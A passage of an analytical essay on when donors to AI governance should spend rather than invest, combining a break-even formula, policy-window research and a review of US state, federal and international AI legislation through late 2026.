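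Cotton-Barratt used the model and estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at a later arrival. The researchers' median guesses were that the early scenario was about a fifth as likely as the later one, that the later one would get ten times the resources, and that current work on the early one was 1.5 times as relevant. Multiplying these (0.22 × 10 × 1.5) makes extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. The individual guesses varied enough to reverse this result. One researcher thought the later scenario would get only 1.4 times the resources.

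### The floor that people set

As *c* grows, the term *s*/*c* shrinks toward zero, and *G* approaches *R* × *q* ÷ ((1 − *s*)*h*), because only the human share still costs anything. With *h* at 1, the table gives how many times more work a dollar buys than today, before any investment return:

| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times cheaper | AI 100 times cheaper | AI free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
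| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the standard form: if a fraction *P* of a computation can run in parallel on *N* processors, the speed-up is 1 ÷ ((1 − *P*) + *P*/*N*). The table uses this formula, with *s* in place of *P* and *c* in place of *N*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working with AI, where the novel part of a task is the part that doesn't speed up. Jones gives a plainer example in the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate.

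The table also helps show the source of the disagreement about saving. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI to fully replace human staff, which puts the donor in the bottom row. With a tenfold return and AI 100 times cheaper, *G* is then 1,000*q*, and almost no opportunity is urgent enough to fund today. Someone who thinks half of governance work will stay human gets 19.8*q* from the same return and AI price. Further falls in that price would do little to narrow the gap between the two estimates.

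A donor can't work out *s* from a list of tasks alone, however. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which a person has to check what AI produces. If AI performs several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result, but AI steps scattered among human ones each need their own check. Suppose a $1 million project has ten equal steps, AI can do five of them, and each check costs $40,000. The project costs $545,000 if the five AI steps are in a row and $705,000 if they are all apart, although the task list suggests that *s* is one half in both cases. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this effect in data on how people use AI at work. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people use AI for fewer of those steps when they are more scattered. A research report may have long runs of reading,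 analysis and drafting. Work on a bill tends to alternate between drafting and talking to people, so AI may save less than the task list suggests.

The formula also assumes the donor can buy as much human work as she likes at price *h*, which is reasonable for one donor but doubtful for all of them together. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of GDP, while the human work on everything else stays fixed. Total output rises by less than a fifth. By contrast, a single donor who could automate a third of her project for free would get 50% more work for her money, because she could spend the savings hiring more people. If every donor tries this at once, they mostly bid up the same people's pay.

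### Opportunities that come back

A donor who misses a bill this year may get another chance, which raises *q*. If policy windows open at random, at an average rate of *μ* a year, the chance that at least one opens within *T* years is 1 − *e*^(−*μT*). With one window every two years on average, *μ* is 0.5, and the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or about 0.78. The expected number of windows in that time is 1.5, but some three-year periods have several and about a fifth have none.

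If the next window is as good as today's, *q* is 0.78. *G* is then about 15 in the first of the three cases, 1.5 in the second and 0.3 in the third, so the donor saves in the first two and spends in the last. If the next window offers half as much, perhaps because the new bill is weaker or takes effect too late to govern some important systems, *q* drops to 0.39. The donor still saves in the first case, where *G* is 7.7, but now spends in the second, where it is 0.77.

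The donor has a 78% chance of a usable window within three years only if she is ready to act throughout them. If her investments need the first two years to grow, only a window in the third year helps, and the chance of one is 39%. Doubt about how often windows open also lowers the 78% figure. A donor who thinks windows are equally likely to open every two years or every ten should average the three-year chances of 78% and 26% to get 52%.

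A window may also reopen after the decision has stopped mattering much. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045. People working on AI safety would have 20 more years to learn and build resources, but they might lack great ways to spend the money because the field had become crowded or AI development had moved to China. If development had moved, a US law could pass on schedule but cover less of the technology than the same law would today, and *q* should include that loss as well.

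### What the rule leaves out

Multiplying an average *R* by an average *q* can be badly misleading, because the two may move in opposite directions. For example, a donor might face two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly, her money grows 19-fold, and only 5% of today's leverage remains. In the other, progress is slow, her money doesn't grow, and 95% remains. The average *R* is 10 and the average *q* is 0.5, which give a *G* of 9.9. But *R* × *q* is 0.95 in both futures, so the true *G* is 1.9. A donor should calculate *G* in each scenario and then average the results.

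The formula also leaves out what donors learn by spending early. Suppose a donor with $51 million spends $1 million now, and the experience makes her other $50 million 2% more effective. That improvement is worth as much as the $1 million would have been if she had saved it, so whatever the early grants achieve is a net gain, and she should make them however large *G* is. The argument covers only the first small part of a budget, since she will rarely learn as much from a second or third million, and it fails if she could have learned the same lessons by watching other donors.

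Value drift has an effect in the same direction and is easier to include. If there is a 20% chance that the saved money goes to something the donor wouldn't now approve of and does nothing for her original goal, *G* falls by a fifth. With tenfold growth and no contest, the break-even *q* rises only from 5% to 6%. Where influence depends on shares, it rises from 50% to 63%, which is enough to change some decisions.

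Assuming fixed proportions, on the other hand, may make saving look worse than it is. Better analysis can replace some human work, for instance when a thorough brief saves a lobbyist two meetings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research using the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them, much like *s* and *c*, but allows some flexibility between tasks. With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI labor, a fixed group of researchers in that model can produce about six times what they could alone, compared with twice under fixed proportions. Nobody has measured how flexible governance work is, and analysis can't replace a vote or a signature. But a donor can also choose projects that suit the tools, and in 2029 she might fund thousands of compliance checks that nobody would have paid people to do.

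Money can also do harm, and then the ratio no longer makes sense. If a bill would make things worse, a *G* of 20 means that waiting would let the donor do 20 times the damage. Even for a promising bill, the chance of harm changes the comparison. Suppose it has an 80% chance of doing some good and a 20% chance of doing equal harm, for a net value of 0.6. If two more years of evidence would cut the chance of harm to 10%, the net value rises to 0.8 and *q* rises by a third. Waiting also carries a risk of harm. MacAskill and Davidson worry that spending too much at once attracts grifters or distorts a field, and a donor who has saved for years will be trying to spend a lot quickly.

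## How to tell whether a legislative window is closing

For a bill, the hardest input to estimate is *q*, the leverage of later work relative to today's. It depends on whether a policy window is closing and when a similar one will open. Most research on policy windows starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the political scientist John Kingdon studied how health and transport issues came to the US federal government's attention.

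Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. In the problem stream, officials' attention jumps from one problem to another, often after an accident. In the policy stream, specialists slowly work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood give politicians reasons to act or to do nothing. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that policy changes markedly only when all three streams meet during a brief window.

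Most windows close unused. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares a window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right. Policymakers' attention shifts often, but they rarely have a workable proposal ready before it shifts again.

Getting an issue onto the agenda isn't enough either. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later version of the theory with two windows. During the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. During the decision window, political leaders have to find a majority and get past anyone with a veto. A donor who hears that a window is open should ask which one, because a year of crowded hearings can end without a vote.

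### Windows with dates and windows without

*Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett 1998) divides Kingdon's policy windows into four types. Routine windows follow the calendar of elections, sessions, budgets and expiring laws. The annual US defense bill is one example, because members of Congress try to attach many other measures to it. Random windows follow accidents and other crises, such as an airliner crash. The other two types fall between these in predictability. Discretionary windows open when a politician chooses to take up an issue, and spillover windows open when an issue gets attention because a related one already has it.

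Howlett looked for each type of window in Canada's federal Parliament from 1977 to 1992, using monthly mentions of acid rain, nuclear power, capital punishment, drug abuse, Native affairs and the constitution. Mentions of all six issues rose and fell in cycles, and he found no evidence of random windows. All six correlated with throne speeches, in which the government announces its plans, and five with budgets. Total mentions bunched around elections. Native affairs and the constitution rose and fell together, which suggests spillover. Capital punishment was the only issue on which newspaper coverage clearly preceded debate in Parliament, by about two months.

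Howlett's results suggest that a good deal of political attention follows a calendar the donor can look up, but they don't show that accidents are unimportant. Parliament's recesses would produce cycles in mentions of almost anything, and a single disaster would barely show up in a test of whether a 15-year series looks random. Howlett also studied only six issues, many of his correlations were weak, and he counted mentions rather than laws.

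A scheduled date helps the saver decide when to spend. If a law expires in 2030 and a campaign to change it takes two years, she can keep her money invested until 2028. But missing a scheduled window can mean a long wait for the next one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of US membership in the World Trade Organization, which Congress could reconsider only once every five years. It also reports that renewals make up a fairly small part of what lobbyists work on, so many issues have no such date.

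Windows also differ in how long they stay open. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis compares two that opened after major shocks. He considers the window for US national security policy to have been permanently open since 2001, while the window for banking policy opened after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008 and stayed open for a limited time. He hypothesizes that a permanently open window leads to changes across a wider range of policy areas, though not necessarily to bigger changes. Even a temporary window can last a while. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the banking crisis, 22 months after Lehman failed.

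If AI becomes a permanent concern like national security, a donor who misses the first big law may still be able to influence later ones on related subjects. If legislators instead treat it like banking, she may have to wait a long time after one large bill for another chance.

### What survives of the theory

After the fact, an analyst can always explain a bill's passage by saying a window was open, and its failure by saying the streams didn't meet. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 studies, most of them chosen by an expert on Kingdon's theory to illustrate its use, and found that few engaged seriously with wider research on policymaking. They blame the theory's low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read a couple of chapters of Kingdon and write a publishable case study without a hypothesis to test.

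In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. Published cases may also make windows look easier to use than they are. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy toward Myanmar, makes this point about success stories in foreign policy.

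Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, think some of this criticism is out of date. Researchers now have common hypotheses and better measures of the main concepts, and have tested parts of the theory statistically, although storytelling and confirmation bias remain a danger. The central hypothesis is only that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready, and somebody pushes. A donor can use that as a checklist, but she can't use it to predict when a window will open or close. To learn from her own predictions, she has to write them down before the vote.

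### How often anything changes

Baumgartner and colleagues avoided the bias toward success stories by choosing issues at random. Between 1999 and 2002 they asked Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years each. Policy was unchanged on 68 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the rest, 13 had seen modest change and 27 significant change by the end of the four years. Lobbying on most of the issues went on for at least six years.

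Policy changed on 30 issues in the first two years but on only 10 of the remaining 68 in the next two. If policy on an issue had not changed during one Congress, it therefore had about a 15% chance of changing in the next.

A legislative window is closing when a bill's chance of passing is well above normal today. Suppose an advocate says that a bill has a 40% chance this year and will have a 15% chance next time. If money's effect is roughly proportional to the bill's chance, the advocate is claiming a *q* of a little under 0.4, and a donor can ask for the evidence behind both percentages. Low odds alone don't tell her whether to spend or save. If a bill has a 15% chance in this Congress and the same chance in the next, *q* is about 1, and she loses only time by waiting.

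Money only weakly predicted which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Strong coalitions tend to attract strong opponents, and one side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy had that advantage on seven of these and kept the policy on six. Challengers had it on the other twelve and got a change on five, hardly better than the 40% rate on all issues with organized groups on both sides. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that total spending can cancel out while the positions of a few top groups still affect which policies pass.

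An extra dollar may still achieve something, because groups spend most where they expect a hard fight, which hides some of the effect of their money. Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated the effect of a side's resources relative to its opponents', allowing for the role of government officials. Moving a challenger from the 20th to the 80th percentile raised its chance of winning some change within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years they found no significant effect, possibly because money mostly brings forward changes that would have happened anyway. Two years is a short time for most laws, but it could matter a great deal if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

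### Four questions about an urgent bill

A donor who hears that a bill can't wait should ask:

1. What event would close the window?
2. Who gains from delay?
3. Does a comparable window have a date?
4. Does a finished proposal exist?

The closing event should be something anyone can check, such as the last day of a session, the sponsor's retirement, or a federal vote on preempting (overriding) state laws on the same subject. "Momentum will fade" is too vague to be proven wrong. Even specific predictions are often mistaken. Baumgartner and colleagues quote a lobbyist who argued in 2001 for keeping US sanctions on Cuba because Fidel Castro's government was close to collapse. The lobbyist expected dramatic change within a year. In late 2007, Castro was ill but alive, his brother was in charge, and farm groups were still trying to open up trade.

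Delay usually suits people who like the current policy, since they win if nothing happens. If they are also getting stronger, for example because an industry is hiring lobbyists and gaining customers who would dislike new rules, the same influence will cost more later. But delay can help the donor's side if evidence of harm is accumulating or a hostile committee chair is about to leave. Opponents may also react to the donor's spending. In Baumgartner's sample, the more resources the side seeking change had, the more its opponents tended to have. A loud campaign may bring in companies that would have ignored a quiet one.

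The next comparable window might be a new session, a renewal, or a similar bill in another state. It might also be in another branch of government. When Congress dropped a trade bill's provision allowing generic AIDS drugs for Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

Sometimes the later window is better. In Baumgartner's estimates, a challenger's chance of change within two years was 6% if the administration opposed the change and 24% if it didn't. For a bill that the current US administration opposes, a better window could open at the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029. If the president's opposition explained the whole difference, *q* would be about 4, a strong reason to save. The true figure is probably lower, since presidents may oppose some proposals that were going to fail anyway. A 2029 law could also come too late for the systems that matter most.

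A proposal is finished only when lawyers have checked the text, likely opponents have read it, and the sponsor knows which clauses she would give up to get a majority. If none of this has happened and the session ends in six weeks, advertising for the bill will probably achieve little, even if the deadline is real. A donor would do better to pay for that work in time for the next window.

Suppose a state bill on reporting AI accidents dies unless the legislature votes by August 31. The donor thinks there is a 70% chance that a similar bill returns next year, when industry opposition will halve what her money achieves, so *q* is 0.35. With the earlier figures for AI, a tenfold return and no contest over shares, *G* is 19.8*q*, or 6.9, and she should save even though the window is closing. If rivals' money grows as fast as hers, *G* is 1.98*q*, or 0.69, and she should spend. But suppose the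 bill's text is also unfinished, which halves what her money can achieve this year, and will be ready by next year. Then *q* doubles to 0.7, *G* rises to 1.4, and she should save everything except what it costs to finish the text.

### Paying to be ready

Nobody can predict when an accident will happen, so a donor can't plan to start two years before one. Advocates of early spending therefore say it should pay for drafts, trained staff and trusting relationships with contacts in advance. Cairney quotes Kingdon's warning that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." Proposals for major change take years or decades to develop. One person suggests an idea, and many others alter it and get used to it as they do, which Kingdon called softening.

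The American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 is a common example. Johnson and Madin point out in *Paradigm Shifts in Security Strategy* that people had long understood the flaws in US counterterrorism, but nobody fixed them until a disaster supplied the money and motivation. The forum post *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* notes that Congress passed the PATRIOT Act the month after the attacks, long before any investigation was complete. Many ideas for aviation security were ready to use because of debates after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and the loss of TWA Flight 800.

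Readiness may also affect whether an accident opens a window at all. Signé cites Thomas Birkland, who found that disasters don't automatically open windows and that it helps to have organized groups ready to mobilize. The think tank PPI, in a commentary on Baumgartner's study, describes years of stalemate followed by sudden movement, which favors whoever is already well placed.

Advance preparation isn't always necessary. Cairney and Jones describe work by Baumgartner and Bryan Jones in which radical change comes quickly, without years of getting policymakers used to an idea, because the decision moves to people who are less committed to existing policy. The 22 months between Lehman's failure and the Dodd–Frank Act also left time to develop new proposals. The case for preparing proposals in advance is strongest when legislators act within weeks.

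Staying ready is also expensive if the accident takes a long time to come. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prepared group costs $400,000 a year and raises a bill's chance of passing by five percentage points when a window opens. If a window opens every five years on average, the group costs $2 million per window and adds 2.5 points per million dollars. If one opens every fifteen years, it adds less than one point per million. The group looks like better value if its staff can work on scheduled bills in the meantime.

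Savings can also let a donor act quickly. A donor who can sell her shares in a day can pay for a campaign in the week after an accident, provided there is a competent group to fund. If her wealth is in private stock, she may not be able to raise the money in time.

### If AI can write the draft in a day

Someone who favors saving could object that this argument dates from when drafting was slow. If AI can write a bill overnight, along with a plain-language summary and answers to fifty objections, there seems little point in paying people to keep drafts ready.

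This is largely right about the text, but it is a poor reason to save funds for later. AI already makes drafting cheap, so a donor won't gain much by waiting for a lower price. A group can write its drafts now and use AI to revise them as the technology changes.

Waiting for other people's responses takes longer than drafting. Suppose a bill needs eight weeks of drafting, then six two-week rounds of comments from legislative staff, agencies and companies, or 20 weeks in all. AI that drafts in a day cuts this to just over 12 weeks. If the window lasts six weeks, a group starting from scratch still misses it. A group that has already completed four rounds needs four more weeks and finishes in time.

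AI might shorten the rounds as well. Staff with good AI assistants could review a text in an afternoon, and a drafter could use AI to predict most of their objections beforehand. If each round took three days, all six would take 18 days, and even the unprepared group would make the deadline. This is the best case for waiting, but it assumes that rounds are slow because of reading rather than bargaining. AI would not help a legislator who needs a week to find out whether her party will accept a clause.

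Other groups will also be able to draft bills cheaply. A committee that receives 200 competent bills after an accident can't consider them all, and Cairney warns that bombarding policymakers with evidence may make them pay less attention. The committee's staff will probably turn first to people they already know. Cheap drafting makes these trusted contacts more valuable relative to drafts, so early money should go mainly to people who build relationships with staff.

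A network that a group builds in 2027 may be of little use by 2031 if nobody maintains it, because committee staff change jobs and legislators lose elections. Regular work on scheduled bills keeps those contacts current and lets the donor see whether anyone in the legislature reads what the group writes.

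## What US and international AI lawmaking shows so far

California's recent AI legislation is close to a test of whether a missed chance to pass a law returns. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the severe harms that frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

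The opportunity to legislate came back within a year, and the second bill, SB 53, became law. But it requires much less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have.

### What California lost in a year

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and company rules by the think tank CSIS, shows that SB 53 left out two of SB 1047's requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, including copies and modified versions, and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire outside evaluators, but they removed this from the final text, so a company only has to disclose whether it used one. The deadline for reporting a serious incident went from 72 hours in SB 1047 to 15 days in SB 53, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

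| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | yes | no | no | no |
| Duties on computing providers | yes | no | no | no |
| Outside audits | required | optional | optional | required |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes | no | yes |
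| Loss of control over AI as a listed risk | no | yes | yes | yes |

SB 53 also added loss of human control over AI to the risks that developers have to manage, making it the first of these bills to do so.

How much a donor lost from the veto of SB 1047 depends on which parts of the bill she cared about. If she mainly wanted published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers, she lost about a year. If she wanted the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers, she lost almost everything, because no newer state bill in the comparison includes them. In the break-even rule, *q* is the leverage of later work relative to today's. The first donor might put *q* at 0.8 and the second at 0.1. If AI does half the work almost for free and rivals' money grows as fast as the donor's, *G* is 1.98*q*. That makes *G* about 1.6 for the first donor, who should have saved, and 0.2 for the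 second, who should have spent.

SB 1047 was also an unusual chance to enact strict AI rules, because the legislature had passed it and it needed only Governor Newsom's signature. According to CSIS, even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome, and the legislators who negotiated the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power. It is unclear whether more money in 2024 would have changed Newsom's mind. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller dangerous ones. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, but legislators dropped that clause and Newsom signed the bill anyway. This suggests that his stated objection to SB 1047 was probably not the decisive one, and that advocates would have wasted some of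 any money they spent answering it.

### New York between the vote and the signature

The New York Senate approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. A New York governor can use the time between passage and signing to negotiate changes, which the legislature then passes as a "chapter amendment".

CSIS compared earlier texts of RAISE with the final one and found that the bill lost its whistleblower protections, a requirement for outside evaluation that had met fierce opposition, and a category covering distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Some of these cuts may have come before the June vote. The bill also got stronger in some ways. The final version added loss of control to its list of risks and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline that California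 had given up. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A donor who stops funding advocacy when a legislature votes can therefore lose part of what she paid for. A donor could also have planned for this six-month window, because its start was known and its end was roughly known.

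The lost provisions matter less because New York is not the only state with a law. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters and much of their staff in California, where SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Both states dropped an audit requirement in 2025, but less than a year later it returned in Illinois, where legislators had passed SB 315 by June 2026. Large developers have customers in every state, so one state can restore much of what two others removed.

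### Can Congress close the states' door?

Federal preemption is the clearest candidate for an event that permanently ends policy opportunities. If Congress forbids states to regulate AI development, money saved to campaign for state laws on that subject can no longer serve that purpose. Advocates warned throughout 2025 that Congress was about to do this.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The sponsors had been negotiating a five-year version shortly before, so the threat was more serious than the near-unanimous vote makes it look. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to use the annual defense bill but then dropped that plan too (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense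 bill*).

In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state legislatures could still pass AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws through legislation. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted by Biometric Update.

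None of these four preemption attempts in nine months overrode a state law. Supporters of preemption needed only one success, so opponents had to defeat every attempt. A donor who saved after the 99–1 vote because the matter seemed settled would have been proved wrong within five months.

The proposals also got narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. An accompanying document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists a California law on disclosing training data among those the bill would override. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll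 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the word has no separate meaning in the bill.

Three years would still be a long time if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn today's state laws from a minimum into a maximum. Trahan's side answered, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, that the draft would make the best of the state laws the national standard.

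Preemption is a weaker reason to hurry a state bill than it first appears, because it would also suspend laws that states have already passed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Congress overrides state laws on AI development before a later state campaign can succeed. That campaign then has 60% of its original value. But a state law passed today is also at risk. If the override comes, the law survives only to the extent that Congress copies it. Suppose copying preserves a quarter of its value. Today's law is then worth 60% plus a quarter of 40%, or 70%, of what it would be worth without the threat, and *q* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 0.86. If Congress copied nothing, *q* would be 1, because the threat would reduce the value of early and late work equally. (This ignores the good that today's law does before Congress acts, which favors spending early.)

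Congress seems inclined to copy state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft closely follows the California, New York and Illinois laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers. If copying preserved three quarters of a state law's value, *q* would fall to 0.67. The best argument for funding a state bill early may therefore be that Congress will use its text.

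Advocates can influence how much state law a federal bill overrides only until Congress passes it, so a donor who wants states to remain free to regulate AI has to fund that advocacy now.

### The window that was "closing" in July

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

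The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which narrows the preemption clause. The act also requires the largest developers to submit to independent audits and creates a new Commerce Department official to receive their incident reports, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. No state law includes the act's emergency power, which, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary issue orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when catastrophe is imminent.

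That power is the closest thing yet to a revival of SB 1047's shutdown rule. SB 1047 would have required companies to build an off switch for their models in advance, whereas an official would issue an emergency order during a crisis. The order would be less useful if nobody had prepared a way to carry it out.

In a statement on Capitol Releases, a policy director at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, credited the changes to "substantial engagement and feedback." Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) agreed that the bill had improved, but objected that it still overrode state laws and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. ARI had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. It's hard to say how much they mattered, since many other people were telling her the same thing. But only organizations that already had staff and a position could use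 those seven weeks.

Supporters said Congress had to act fast. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that "the window to get AI policy right is closing." Trahan's side described a race to pass the bill before the next major incident.

HB 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had voted on AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it dies and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

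On October 16 Politico published another proposed bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

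Safety groups could wait without losing much while Congress was doing nothing, but they lose more by waiting once a leading AI company offers a bill. When members of Congress already have the company's finished text, a group without its own can only react to it. Anthropic's response to the criticism also suggests that quick objections can change a draft, provided someone is already being paid to read it.

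### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. This made the failure to pass a bill in 2026 look fortunate to anyone who wanted strict rules on frontier AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted that Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. If he is right, the window that Peters thought was closing in July was about to widen.

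Saving in July worked out for donors because of the election result, but it wasn't clearly the right choice at the time. The size of the Democratic victory surprised almost everyone, and a Republican win could have brought back a broad moratorium.

The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump also keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's figures, Democrats would be 29 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. So a strong law needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Hashim thinks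 the midterm defeat may make Trump more willing to sign, but cautions that nothing about him is certain.

The most worrying precedent is social media regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes Casey Newton's argument that Congress debated how to regulate social media after the 2016 election but never passed anything meaningful, and that judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. Lawmakers cared about the subject for years, so advocates could have said at almost any point that a better chance was coming. Congress kept holding hearings, but these opportunities didn't lead to a law.

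*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found in September that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but that progress might be slow. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, with a federal standard possible. In Baumgartner's sample, policy changed within two years in 31% of cases. A new majority that has promised action should make change more likely than that, but the president could veto a strong law, so a donor would be wrong to treat one as nearly certain.

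For a donor investing money until 2029, the date of a federal framework matters more than the exact odds of one. If Congress passes a framework in 2027, it will write the definitions, choose the agency and set the limits on state law before that money is available. The donor would then have to seek amendments to a law that the agency and industry were already used to. The June draft would give later donors another opportunity, because its override of state laws ends after three years. If Congress kept that clause in a law passed in 2027, the states would regain their powers in 2030 unless supporters of preemption got Congress to renew the override. A donor who prefers to save could push for such an expiry date now and reserve money for the fight over renewal.

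### Pledges without deadlines

International agreements provide some of the best support for the claim that time is running out. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in England, which recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments then lost interest in the subject. CSIS says the later summits moved from safety toward investment and adoption, and their names changed accordingly. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in India was called the AI Impact Summit.

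In November 2026, a smaller group took up safety again. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A company could therefore decide that outside testing is never appropriate and still claim to have kept its promise. The signers also set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

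An earlier voluntary agreement, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, had more signatories. Twenty companies joined, including Google and Meta. CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well companies had honored the commitments and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline isn't binding, because a secretary-general can't require governments to negotiate. His term ends on December 31, so his successor will be in office for almost all of the 12 months he proposed.

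The 2023 coalition included the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, and the 2026 coalition includes neither. Donors lost a chance for talks that might have led to binding commitments. However, the Bletchley Declaration contained no enforceable duties either, and nobody has shown that the two countries would have accepted any in 2023. The appeal for a 2027 framework deserves similar caution. Funding a few experts who attend the talks may be worthwhile, in case governments start bargaining seriously. A large campaign timed to November 2027 would be a poor use of money, since nothing happens if the date passes.

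### What it cost

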